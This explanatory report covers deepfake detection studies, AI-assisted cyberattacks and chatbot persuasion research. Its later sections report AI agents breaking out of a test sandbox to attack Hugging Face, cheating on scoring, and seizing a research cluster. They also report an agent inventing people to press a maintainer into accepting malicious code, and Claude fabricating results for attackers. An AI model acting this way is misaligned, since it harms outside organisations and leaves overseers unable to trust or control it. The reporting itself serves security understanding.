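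People and software also made different mistakes. When the pooled judgement of several people was confidently wrong, they had usually mistaken a good fake for a real video, while the pooled detectors usually erred by labelling a real video fake. The researchers therefore combined the human and software judgements.

| Who judged | Accuracy on DF40 | Accuracy on CharadesDF |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
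| One detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Several people, pooled | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| All detectors, pooled | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors, pooled | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Pooling about six people's ratings of each video helped a great deal. Adding the detectors helped on the clear footage but not on the home videos, despite the paper's title. Postiglione and colleagues stress that combining people and detectors eliminated confident errors, but this is partly because they averaged the two sets of scores. The average could be confidently wrong only if both people and detectors leaned at least slightly towards the wrong answer.

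### Full scenes from the generators of 2025 and 2026

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested much newer fakes in *DF26*. They started with 271 real clips, each showing one person speaking, for example to a webcam or in a television studio. A language model described each clip, and seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 produced matching scenes from the descriptions. The three open-weight generators also made versions that started from the first frame of the real clip. Every clip was five seconds long and silent.

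The viewers were volunteer students, mostly from technical universities, who completed 232 sessions of 30 clips each. They caught 52.6 per cent of the new fakes and recognised 76.0 per cent of the real clips, calling the other 24 per cent fake. They were therefore more than twice as likely to say "fake" when a clip was fake, and their accuracy on an equal mixture would be about 64 per cent. Shykula and colleagues call the 52.6 per cent figure "barely above chance", but it should be compared with the 24 per cent of real clips called fake, not with 50 per cent.

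The average also combines widely differing results for different generators. Students called fake 25.2 per cent of the clips that the distilled version of LTX 2.3, an open-weight model, generated from a real first frame. They called real clips fake at almost the same rate, so they seem to have been unable to tell these fakes from real footage. The figure comes from only 107 answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 33 per cent. Each clip took about three minutes to generate on one data-centre chip.

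The most highly rated generators were not always the most deceptive. Grok Imagine 1.0 had the highest rating of the seven on a public leaderboard, but the students caught 76.5 per cent of its clips. HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the lowest rating, and they caught only 42.7 per cent of the clips it made from text alone. This may be because viewers prefer polished videos to ones that look like ordinary recordings.

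Shykula and colleagues report detector performance as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake clip above a random real one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect detection gives 100. On the new clips, the best of nine detectors reached 69.7 per cent. Another, DFD-FCG, scored 49.8 per cent, down from 94.3 per cent on a collection of face swaps and animated faces.

Even a single detector's results depended heavily on which model generated the video. PwTF-DVD scored 92.9 on text-to-video clips from Wan 2.2, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and 26.7 on clips from Google's Veo 3.1. A score far below 50 means the detector usually rated the fakes as more authentic than the real videos. Reversing its ratings would help with Veo but ruin its results on Wan, and someone checking a clip doesn't know which model generated it.

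All nine detectors had been trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset of manipulated faces. To find out how much this mattered, the team retrained the best detector on new clips from one generator and tested it on clips from all seven. The test clips excluded the type of scene used for retraining.

| Training material | Average AUROC | On Grok Imagine | On Kling 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face manipulations from 2019 | 76.0 | 66.5 | 71.0 |
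| HunyuanVideo clips | 82.3 | 96.8 | 69.9 |
| Wan 2.2 clips | 76.6 | 88.5 | 50.6 |
| LTX 2.3 clips | 72.3 | 74.7 | 65.5 |

Old training data evidently explains a good part of the failure, and a company that kept retraining its detector on many new generators might do much better than 69.7. But training on new fakes didn't reliably help. Training on HunyuanVideo clips made the detector nearly perfect on Grok Imagine but slightly worse on Kling, and nobody could have predicted which generator's clips would help.

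Software may still detect things that people can't. The LTX clips that the students mistook for real footage were among the easier ones for several detectors, which scored about 80 on them.

### Why the results differ

In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) found that people performed much better than in most of these studies. They showed short clips of public figures, with sound, to 195 adults aged 21 to 40. Half of the clips were deepfakes from YouTube and similar sources. Participants identified 72 per cent of the fakes. They were less accurate on the fakes than on the real clips, but about equally confident about both.

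The table shows how often people in each study said "fake" about fake items and about real ones. The gap between the two rates measures how well they told them apart.

| Study | Fakes | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues | Mixed media, at browsing speed | 39% | 35% | 3 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, faces | GAN portraits without visible flaws | 31% | 33% | −2 |
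| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, videos | Face manipulations from 2020, 10 seconds | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| Postiglione and colleagues | Face swaps in home videos, about 30 seconds | Not separated | Not separated | About 57 |
| Chen and Goh | Deepfakes of public figures, with sound | 72% | 21% | 51 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Full scenes from 2025–26, 5 seconds, silent | 53% | 24% | 29 |

How often people spot fakes clearly depends on the generator. The best evidence comes from Shykula and colleagues, because their students also judged fakes from two other collections in the same sessions, all as silent five-second clips. The students caught 52.6 per cent of the new fakes, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 per cent of those in the other two collections, and recognised real clips about equally well in all three.

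Newer fakes aren't always harder to spot, though, because the type of clip also matters. Cooke and colleagues used older generators than Shykula's team, but Cooke's participants did worse, probably because they were judging quickly. On clips that Cooke's team showed both with and without sound, accuracy was 55.9 per cent with sound and 50.7 per cent without. Chen and Goh's participants could listen to the voice and consider whether a politician would really say such a thing. The fakes in their study may also have been easier to spot than average, since a deepfake has to be recognisable as one before researchers can collect it.

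Postiglione and colleagues found that people and detection software both did better when the face filled more of the frame, but noise and colour balance affected mostly the software. This suggests that the software relies on fine statistical details that a phone camera can blur or distort. People did slightly better on the phone videos than on the clear footage. They may have noticed the face slipping when someone turned away or raised a mug, although the two groups of participants also saw different kinds of fakes.

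### A million clips

All these experiments used a far higher proportion of fakes than most people see online, often half the items. This difference matters a great deal when a platform wants to scan everything its users upload.

Suppose a platform receives a million clips, of which 1 per cent are fake. Its detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real clips, which is far better than the public detectors did on DF26. It therefore flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fakes and 49,500 of the 990,000 real clips. Only about 15 per cent of the 58,500 flagged clips are fake.

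In general, if a share π of clips is fake, the detector catches a share s of the fakes and it wrongly flags a share f of the real clips, then

share of flagged clips that are fake = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

With so few fakes, the false-alarm rate matters most. Catching every fake would raise the share of flagged clips that are fake only from 15 to 17 per cent. For that share to reach half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because this detector classifies about 95 per cent of clips correctly, while software that never flagged anything would classify about 99 per cent correctly.

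The platform could ask people to review the flagged clips. If reviewers were as good as the students in DF26, and their mistakes were independent of the detector's, they would label about 4,700 of the fakes and 11,900 of the real clips as fake. Fakes would then make up 28 per cent of the clips labelled fake, a higher share than before review, but the reviewers would miss almost half of the fakes the detector caught. Pooling several reviewers' judgements would work better but cost more.

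The same detector is much more useful to a court or newsroom that already has reason to doubt a clip. If half of such clips are fake, about 95 per cent of those it flags will be fake. For the same reason, a high score in an experiment may not carry over to ordinary use. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), human judges had an average precision of almost 99 per cent, meaning that nearly everything they called fake was fake. That figure would fall if fakes were rare, because precision depends on the mix of real and fake clips.

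### People who aren't looking for fakes

Participants in detection experiments usually know that some items are fake. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* tested what happens when they don't. Some people watched five videos, one of which was a deepfake, and others watched only authentic ones. Without a warning, the first group was no more likely than the second to report anything out of the ordinary.

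Another group learned beforehand that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake. The warning made people suspicious, and nearly half marked more than one video as fake, but it apparently didn't make them better at telling real videos from fake ones. Only 21.6 per cent picked out the deepfake and no other video, about the rate expected from choosing one video at random.

### Whether video misleads more than sound or text

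A fake video contains more detail than a fake audio recording or written quotation. This could make it more convincing, but it also gives viewers more to check, and the evidence suggests that the extra detail makes fakes easier to detect. Cooke and colleagues cite an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which adding sound to videos of real and fake political speeches made them easier to tell apart, and their own participants did best on video with sound.

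A fake video that is easy to detect may still be very persuasive to people who don't see through it. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Barari, Lucas and Munger that found political deepfakes about as credible as other fake media, so video doesn't seem to be uniquely deceptive. But the paper also cites evidence that a deepfake can make false text shown alongside it more believable.

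### Knowing that a video is fake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which many people who knew that a video was fake were still influenced by what it seemed to show. The first two experiments used a video of a fictional local official who appears to admit, in a secretly filmed bar conversation, that he took a bribe. Viewers rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". A comparison group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

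In the second experiment, the average rating was −0.29 in the comparison group, 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning, and 0.62 among people who had first read that it was a deepfake. The warning therefore removed a little over 60 per cent of the video's effect. Some of the remaining effect could come from people who didn't believe the warning, but viewers who had read it and accepted that the video was fake still gave an average rating of 0.43. In the first experiment, such viewers gave 0.87.

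Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional setting may have confused people. Participants have to judge an invented man from an invented video, and may treat the confession as part of the story whether or not they are told it is a deepfake. The third experiment, about a vegan influencer who confesses to eating a burger, has the same problem. In real life, viewers would usually know other things about the person.

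Spearing, Clark, Lewandowsky and colleagues ran two larger experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident and then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning again reduced the video's effect on judgements of guilt but did not remove it. In the second experiment, some people also heard a voiceover describing the witness as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The voiceover and warning together cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with presenting her as a respected doctor and giving no warning.

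Part of this remaining effect may be reasonable. The warning said only that someone had flagged the video as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false", so a careful viewer could still give the accusation some weight. The comparison group never heard the accusation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the video from the effect of learning that someone had accused the politician. A written accusation with the same warning would have been a useful comparison.

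Another explanation, from Spearing and colleagues, is that a warning tells people to discard their only account of who was driving without giving them a replacement. This could explain why the chatbot in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiment corrected false beliefs much more successfully, since it rebutted the false claims one by one.

### Dismissing real evidence as fake

The "liar's dividend" is what people gain by dismissing real evidence against them as fake. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments are relevant to it because they also included genuine videos of the same actors, falsely labelled as deepfakes.

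| What viewers read before a genuine confession | Guilt rating, official | Guilt rating, influencer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| A reminder that deepfakes exist | 1.49 | Not tested |
| A statement that this video is a deepfake | 1.29 | 1.56 |

The false label seems to have helped the official. The share of viewers who judged him guilty because of the video fell from 90 per cent without the label to 66 per cent with it. For the influencer, the share fell only from 83 to 79 per cent, and the difference in ratings could easily be due to chance.

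The general reminder is more worrying in some ways, because it says nothing false. It lowered belief in the official's guilt, although it did not make viewers significantly more likely to call the video a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings about deepfakes. A guilty politician might benefit from public anxiety about deepfakes without convincing anyone that a particular video is fake.

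In these experiments, though, the label seemed to come from the platform showing the video. In a real scandal, the denial usually comes from the accused, who has an obvious reason to lie, so it would probably be less effective than a platform's label. The results are better evidence of the damage a platform could do by mislabelling a genuine video, a mistake the detectors in these studies would often have led it to make.

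## Reports of real intrusions carried out with AI

Anthropic, which monitors how people use its Claude models, published an early report of a real intrusion carried out with AI. In mid-2025 it found that a hacker had used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations, including a defence contractor and several healthcare providers. According to Fox News' *Hacker exploits AI chatbot in cybercrime spree*, Claude found weak systems, sorted the stolen files, worked out what each victim could afford and drafted the ransom notes, which demanded from $75,000 to over $500,000. The hacker still directed the work closely.

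### The espionage campaign of September 2025

People did much less of the work in the campaign described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

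People chose the targets and built the software that ran many copies of Claude Code at once. They also falsely told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped the networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. A person had to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take.

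Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace and volume of requests, which at times reached several a second, but it doesn't define a unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, which would make the human share of the time only 3 or 4 per cent. The human share of the important decisions was much larger. Anthropic saw only what passed through Claude, so its estimate leaves out anything the group did by hand elsewhere, which would lower the AI's share.

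Claude also invented results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check everything themselves, whereas in a benchmark a program catches such claims. Anthropic considers this need for manual checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### A zero-day exploit in a criminal's script

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit was a script that targeted a popular tool for administering computers over the web and bypassed its second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. It worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. Criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google alerted the tool's maker and may have stopped them before they started. Google reported no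 victims.

Google inferred AI's role, with "high confidence", from the script, which had tutorial-style comments and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. It had no record of anyone asking a model for the script. The comments and score are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked for a script. Google also argues that the flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, an error that language models spot better than conventional scanning tools do. This makes it plausible that AI found the flaw, but doesn't establish it.

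### Over 1,200 websites for about $5,000

In 2026, criminals began to use AI agents to run whole attack campaigns. In one second-quarter case, an intruder in a company's cloud account used agents to collect thousands of other parties' login details in under six hours, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The agents did the scanning and fixed problems as they arose.

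Reuters reported the campaign with the clearest figures in October, in an article The Business Times published as *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had found about two dozen exposed installations of Cairn, an open-source agent program, that hackers were using for attacks. One belonged to a Chinese-speaking hacker who had started using agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan on 25 September. About three weeks later, the agents had attacked more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies.

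The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and the agents did almost everything else. Successful intrusions typically took about 23 hours. If failed attempts took as long, about 55 attempts must have been running at any moment, far more than one person could manage by hand.

Fagerland put the cost at roughly $5,000 in tokens, or about $4 for each site attacked and $50 for each success. At that price, an attacker can afford the attacks even if about eleven in twelve fail. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that the cost is an estimate and that it is hard to tell which models the hacker used. They were probably DeepSeek, from China, and Claude.

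It is much less clear what the hacker gained, and Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Reuters identified the victims from Cairn's records and contacted them. Deere, the farm equipment maker, said it had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hack had affected only a product support site. The engine maker Cummins was still investigating, two smaller businesses confirmed they were victims, and the others didn't reply. The total of more than 100 seems to come mainly from the agents' own records. Claude invented results in 2025, which is a reason to treat that total as approximate.

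The same report cites the Israeli firm Gambit Security, which documented a series of attacks driven by AI agents in September that breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records.

### ARTEX

ARTEX is a free program that a developer using the name Autumn-27 released in July 2026, supposedly for authorised security testing. It contains no AI model. The user connects one, and ARTEX gives it a set of tools, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. Several unrelated groups soon used it in attacks. The table draws on iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* and The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike*.

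| Campaign | Who reported it | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks, September–October | CrowdStrike, a security company, and the FBI | Several financial firms | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| A South Korean gang | South Korean police | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen; seven arrests |
| Customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, October | Microsoft and the security company Huntress | More than 2,250 customer environments | At least 162 compromised |
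| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, October | CrowdStrike | More than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries | Further activity after the break-in confirmed at nine; about 140 judged compromised |

People remained in charge of the campaigns that investigators have described in detail. The attacker in the bank case used ARTEX to find flaws and break in, then asked Claude to help find Telegram groups where the data might sell, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), Vapor Panda's operator chose the targets, stepped in at decision points and, in at least one case, supplied keys and data from older leaks, while the model selected which commands to run.

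The same article covers a smaller campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, which the security company Kaspersky investigated. People broke in by hand and only later installed an agent from CyberStrikeAI, a similar program. The agent's operators controlled the whole network three to four days later. The stages Kaspersky timed add up to only about six hours, so the agent was apparently idle for most of that period.

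The results in the table are less certain than they look. CrowdStrike's figure of about 140 victims for Vapor Panda includes organisations where it had only moderate confidence that the attack had succeeded. For ConnectWise, IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that the figure of more than 2,250 customers refers to attempts to sign in, although Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* says that the attack "enabled access" to that many. Huntress's count of compromised customers is about 7 per cent of that figure.

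On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, warning that attackers in some intrusions had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and that the tool let people with little technical skill run complex attacks. The alert lists healthcare and government among the targeted sectors, but IBTimes UK notes that it does not name any breached hospital or government department.

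These cases also don't fully support the warning about unskilled attackers. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike considers Vapor Panda a sophisticated group that AI enabled to attack hundreds of organisations at once, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. But Rohit Nambiar of Google called the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated attackers, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. If Meyers is right, the campaign shows what AI adds to existing skill and is weak evidence about novices. RAND's experiment with an agent is more direct evidence about them.

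These tools are easy to notice. According to Google, quoted by Help Net Security, they "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code. iTnews reports that one ARTEX sequence produced 27 events in 23 seconds, faster than any human could type. Defenders therefore have a good chance of noticing an attack if they are watching, but an intruder who needs three hours can finish overnight at a company whose security staff work office hours.

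### exploit_agent and the days after a patch

In September 2026 Google said that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, but on 16 November it reported one such system. Google's analysts had found an exposed server with a set of agents called exploit_agent. Without needing human approval for any step, the agents compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, looked for the flaw that the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it.

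A person had still set up the system and given it access to several models. Comments in its configuration file were in Russian, and one called it a "pilot". The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server held data stolen from victims, but it also held scripts for guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked sites, so the published account doesn't show how much of the data exploit_agent obtained by itself. The account also doesn't give the number of victims.

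The software's makers had already found and fixed the flaws that exploit_agent worked on, though some headlines could suggest that an AI was finding and attacking unknown ones. Security specialists call such flaws N-days, because some number of days has passed since they became known. They are much easier for a model because it has a limited amount to read: the code before and after the fix, the release notes and any published research. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* explains that searching for a zero-day, a flaw not yet known, requires a much broader analysis. ExploitBench also made the task easier for models by showing them the fix.

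Faster exploits for N-days still leave defenders less time. Suppose a company takes 14 days to install patches. If attackers need 10 days to turn a patch into an exploit, the company is exposed for 4 days. If they need one day, it is exposed for 13 days, more than three times as long, even though it patches as quickly as before. Software makers can't avoid the problem by fixing flaws faster, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes.

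OKDiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* reports that in August, researchers used AI to make working exploits within a day for two linked flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Four days after the flaws became public, someone used them to attack hundreds of organisations, probably with a language model's help. Even a company that installed the patch within a week could have been attacked before then.

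According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report. The change between its September and November reports makes this believable, but the forecast deserves some caution because Google sells security products.

### Counts of exploited flaws

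Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with a 2026 average of 11 a month. Published flaws and exploits of all kinds were also rising, and both nearly doubled between January and August, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*.

If published flaws and exploits rose at about the same rate, attackers may have had more flaws to choose from. AI could still be partly responsible, because defenders, including Google, use it to search for flaws. Each flaw they report adds to the number published and gives attackers another patch to study.

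Chance alone probably doesn't explain the jump in August, but one unusual month is weak evidence of a trend. If zero-days turned up independently at an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would happen about once in 440 months. In practice, several often turn up together, because attackers combine flaws in one attack and a single investigation can reveal them all. The totals also don't separate exploits that attackers wrote with AI from those they wrote without it, so they can't show what AI contributed.

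CrowdStrike observed roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. Part of the increase is surely real, given how quickly ARTEX spread, but part may be due to investigators learning to recognize ARTEX's traffic during those weeks.

### What the investigators could see

The evidence for ARTEX attacks is the strongest, because CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Google and the FBI all reported them and South Korean police made arrests. Anthropic is the only source for the 2025 espionage campaign, and Google is the only source for exploit_agent.

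Each company can observe only some of what attackers do. Anthropic can examine requests to Claude, and CrowdStrike can examine its customers' networks and whatever attackers leave exposed. A model developer cannot examine the requests of an attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private machine. Amazon set up decoy systems that recorded agents' activity, but IBTimes UK reports that it could not verify the agents' claims about what they had achieved elsewhere. The operator of exploit_agent, the Cairn hacker and the attacker of the South Korean banks had all left servers open to the internet, and more careful attackers may have escaped notice.

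Some of the announcements also promote the companies' products. Google's post announcing exploit_agent, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), advertised its AI Threat Defense product. In its report on the espionage campaign, Anthropic urges security teams to adopt AI, which it sells. These commercial interests could affect which cases the companies publish and how dramatically they describe them, but they are no reason to think that the companies invented the attacks.

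Most failed attacks go unreported because companies have little reason to announce that someone tried and failed to break in. The Cairn case is valuable partly because its records included the 1,100 sites where the attacks failed as well as the 100 successes.

Few reports compare AI attacks with similar attacks made without AI. Meyers says that a person typing commands typically ran up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. But an agent may need many more commands than an expert to achieve the same thing. Criminals have also used ordinary automated scanners against thousands of websites for years, so finding out what AI added to the Cairn campaign would require knowing how many of the same 1,200 sites such a scanner could have broken into. Meyers says that AI mainly makes existing methods faster and lets attackers use them on more targets, and that organisations with good monitoring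 can still stop them.

### Models that attacked outside systems during tests

The most complete records come from two incidents in July 2026. In both, testers had given AI agents hacking exercises, and the agents attacked real systems outside the exercise without anyone asking them to.

The first involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous system of agents had broken in over a weekend. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible for the breach.

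OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Agents that were stuck escaped from their isolated environment onto the internet and looked for answers on Hugging Face. Most already had the right answer through cheating but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got it. The intrusion did not improve their scores.

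According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers between 11 and 13 July, obtained passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They later took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An independent review by METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

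OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. OpenAI, which calls the incident a "warning shot", then locked away the research model, delayed training of its most advanced models and tightened isolation and monitoring.

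Unlike exploit_agent, these agents found unreported flaws in Hugging Face's software and used them to break into a working company. This is strong evidence of capability because OpenAI had records of the agents' reasoning and actions, and did not have to infer the AI's role from traces left by the intrusion. It is weaker evidence of what criminals could do at the time, because they had no access to the research model and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that apply to customers. However, OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

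The second incident happened at AISI between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the activity and found that it had caused no harm outside AISI's systems. However, AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance kept the attempts from succeeding.

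Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would do this in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled the developers' filters, and a mistake in the instructions for some runs made the task seem impossible by permitted means. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It is now restricting internet access in its exercises and adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run.

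## Evidence of chatbot and automated influence outside the laboratory

Participants in the randomised trials of chatbot persuasion were paid, and nobody argued against the chatbot. Outside the laboratory, a message can change a person's vote only if they come across it, keep reading, and don't hear a good reply before they vote.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how many people would talk with a political chatbot if offered $1 to do so. They advertised the offer on Meta's platforms. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two. If each of those 73 conversations had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, about four people would have changed their position, or one in every 2,300 who saw the offer.

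### What it costs to persuade a voter

The *Journal of Experimental Political Science* published the study in 2026. In two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 were about as persuasive as videos of people making the same case. In the first experiment, both raised support for giving illegal immigrants the lower university fees that state residents pay. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The researchers then worked out the cost of persuading one voter:

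cost per persuaded voter = cost of one exposure / lasting effect of one exposure

| Method | Cost of one exposure | Assumed lasting effect, in points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, recruiting through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, recruiting through Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, recruiting on Prolific, a site for paid survey-takers | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

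*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the published version's range as $48 to $75. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who newly supports a policy, and winning that support is easier than getting someone to switch candidates.

Chatbots are cheaper than the advertisement in this comparison only because of the effects that Chen and colleagues assumed. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain on YouTube, where people pay less attention. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent. The researchers used the lowest for the advertisement but assumed that the chatbots would keep their full effect. If the advertisement kept slightly more than 2 per cent of its effect, it would be as cheap as the cheapest chatbot. At 14 per cent, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The researchers also used a price of $50 per thousand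 showings, which campaign staff reported from the 2024 election, while Google's figures were $2.70 to $8.10.

There is some reason to discount the chatbots less than advertisements, because an advertisement can play to someone who is looking away, whereas a person who ignores a chatbot is not counted as having a conversation. But the table counts anyone who wrote even one message, and counting only people who wrote at least two would raise the $53 figure to about $73. The transcripts also suggested that Prolific's users were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came from Meta.

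The study concludes that traditional methods scale further. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade about 21,000. The comparison with Meta is less clear, because showing the $1 offer to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000 if people kept responding at the same rate. That is about the same as YouTube per person reached. But with the median expert's figure of 14 per cent, YouTube advertising would persuade nearly 300,000 people, so the case for advertising is probably stronger than it appears from the study's main figures.

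Better models could persuade voters at a lower cost, but they wouldn't make anyone more likely to start a conversation. In the later benchmark of seven models, chatbots moved opinion on the same immigration question about one and a half times as much as an advertisement did. If that advantage lasted, it would cut the cost per persuaded voter by about a third.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

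Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the cost of recruiting people by joining existing discussions on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. Over about four months from November 2024, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without telling the forum's users or moderators.

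In some comments the AI claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For one set of comments, a second model estimated the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and the first used these estimates to tailor its argument. A draft of the results claimed that the AI's comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. The rates were about 18 per cent for tailored comments, 17 per cent for untailored ones and 3 per cent for human ones.

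The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers had told them about it. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and no users had agreed to take part. Some had discussed painful subjects with AI accounts whose similar experiences were made up. The researchers' instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish.

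The results support few conclusions because nobody outside the team can check them. The human comments were a poor comparison, since they came from anyone who replied, including people who made little effort or arrived after the poster had left. Posters give up nothing by awarding a delta, and they come to the forum asking for counterarguments. Some of the AI's success may have come from its invented life stories, which an honest chatbot couldn't use. The small difference between tailored and untailored comments fits the *Science* trial, where personal data added little.

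The experiment is better evidence that AI accounts can take part in a busy forum for months without most users objecting, although Reddit said it had detected many of the accounts.

### Voters who ask chatbots for information

People come to chatbots on their own, so chatbot companies don't have to look for an audience. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes a representative survey of 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32 per cent said they had sought information relevant to their vote. This group amounts to about 13 per cent of all eligible voters, a far larger share than responded to the offers on Meta.

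AISI then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people to test how such use affects political knowledge. Participants rated their belief in true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, then rated the claims again. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost the same amount with either tool. This held even when the researchers told the chatbot to be persuasive.

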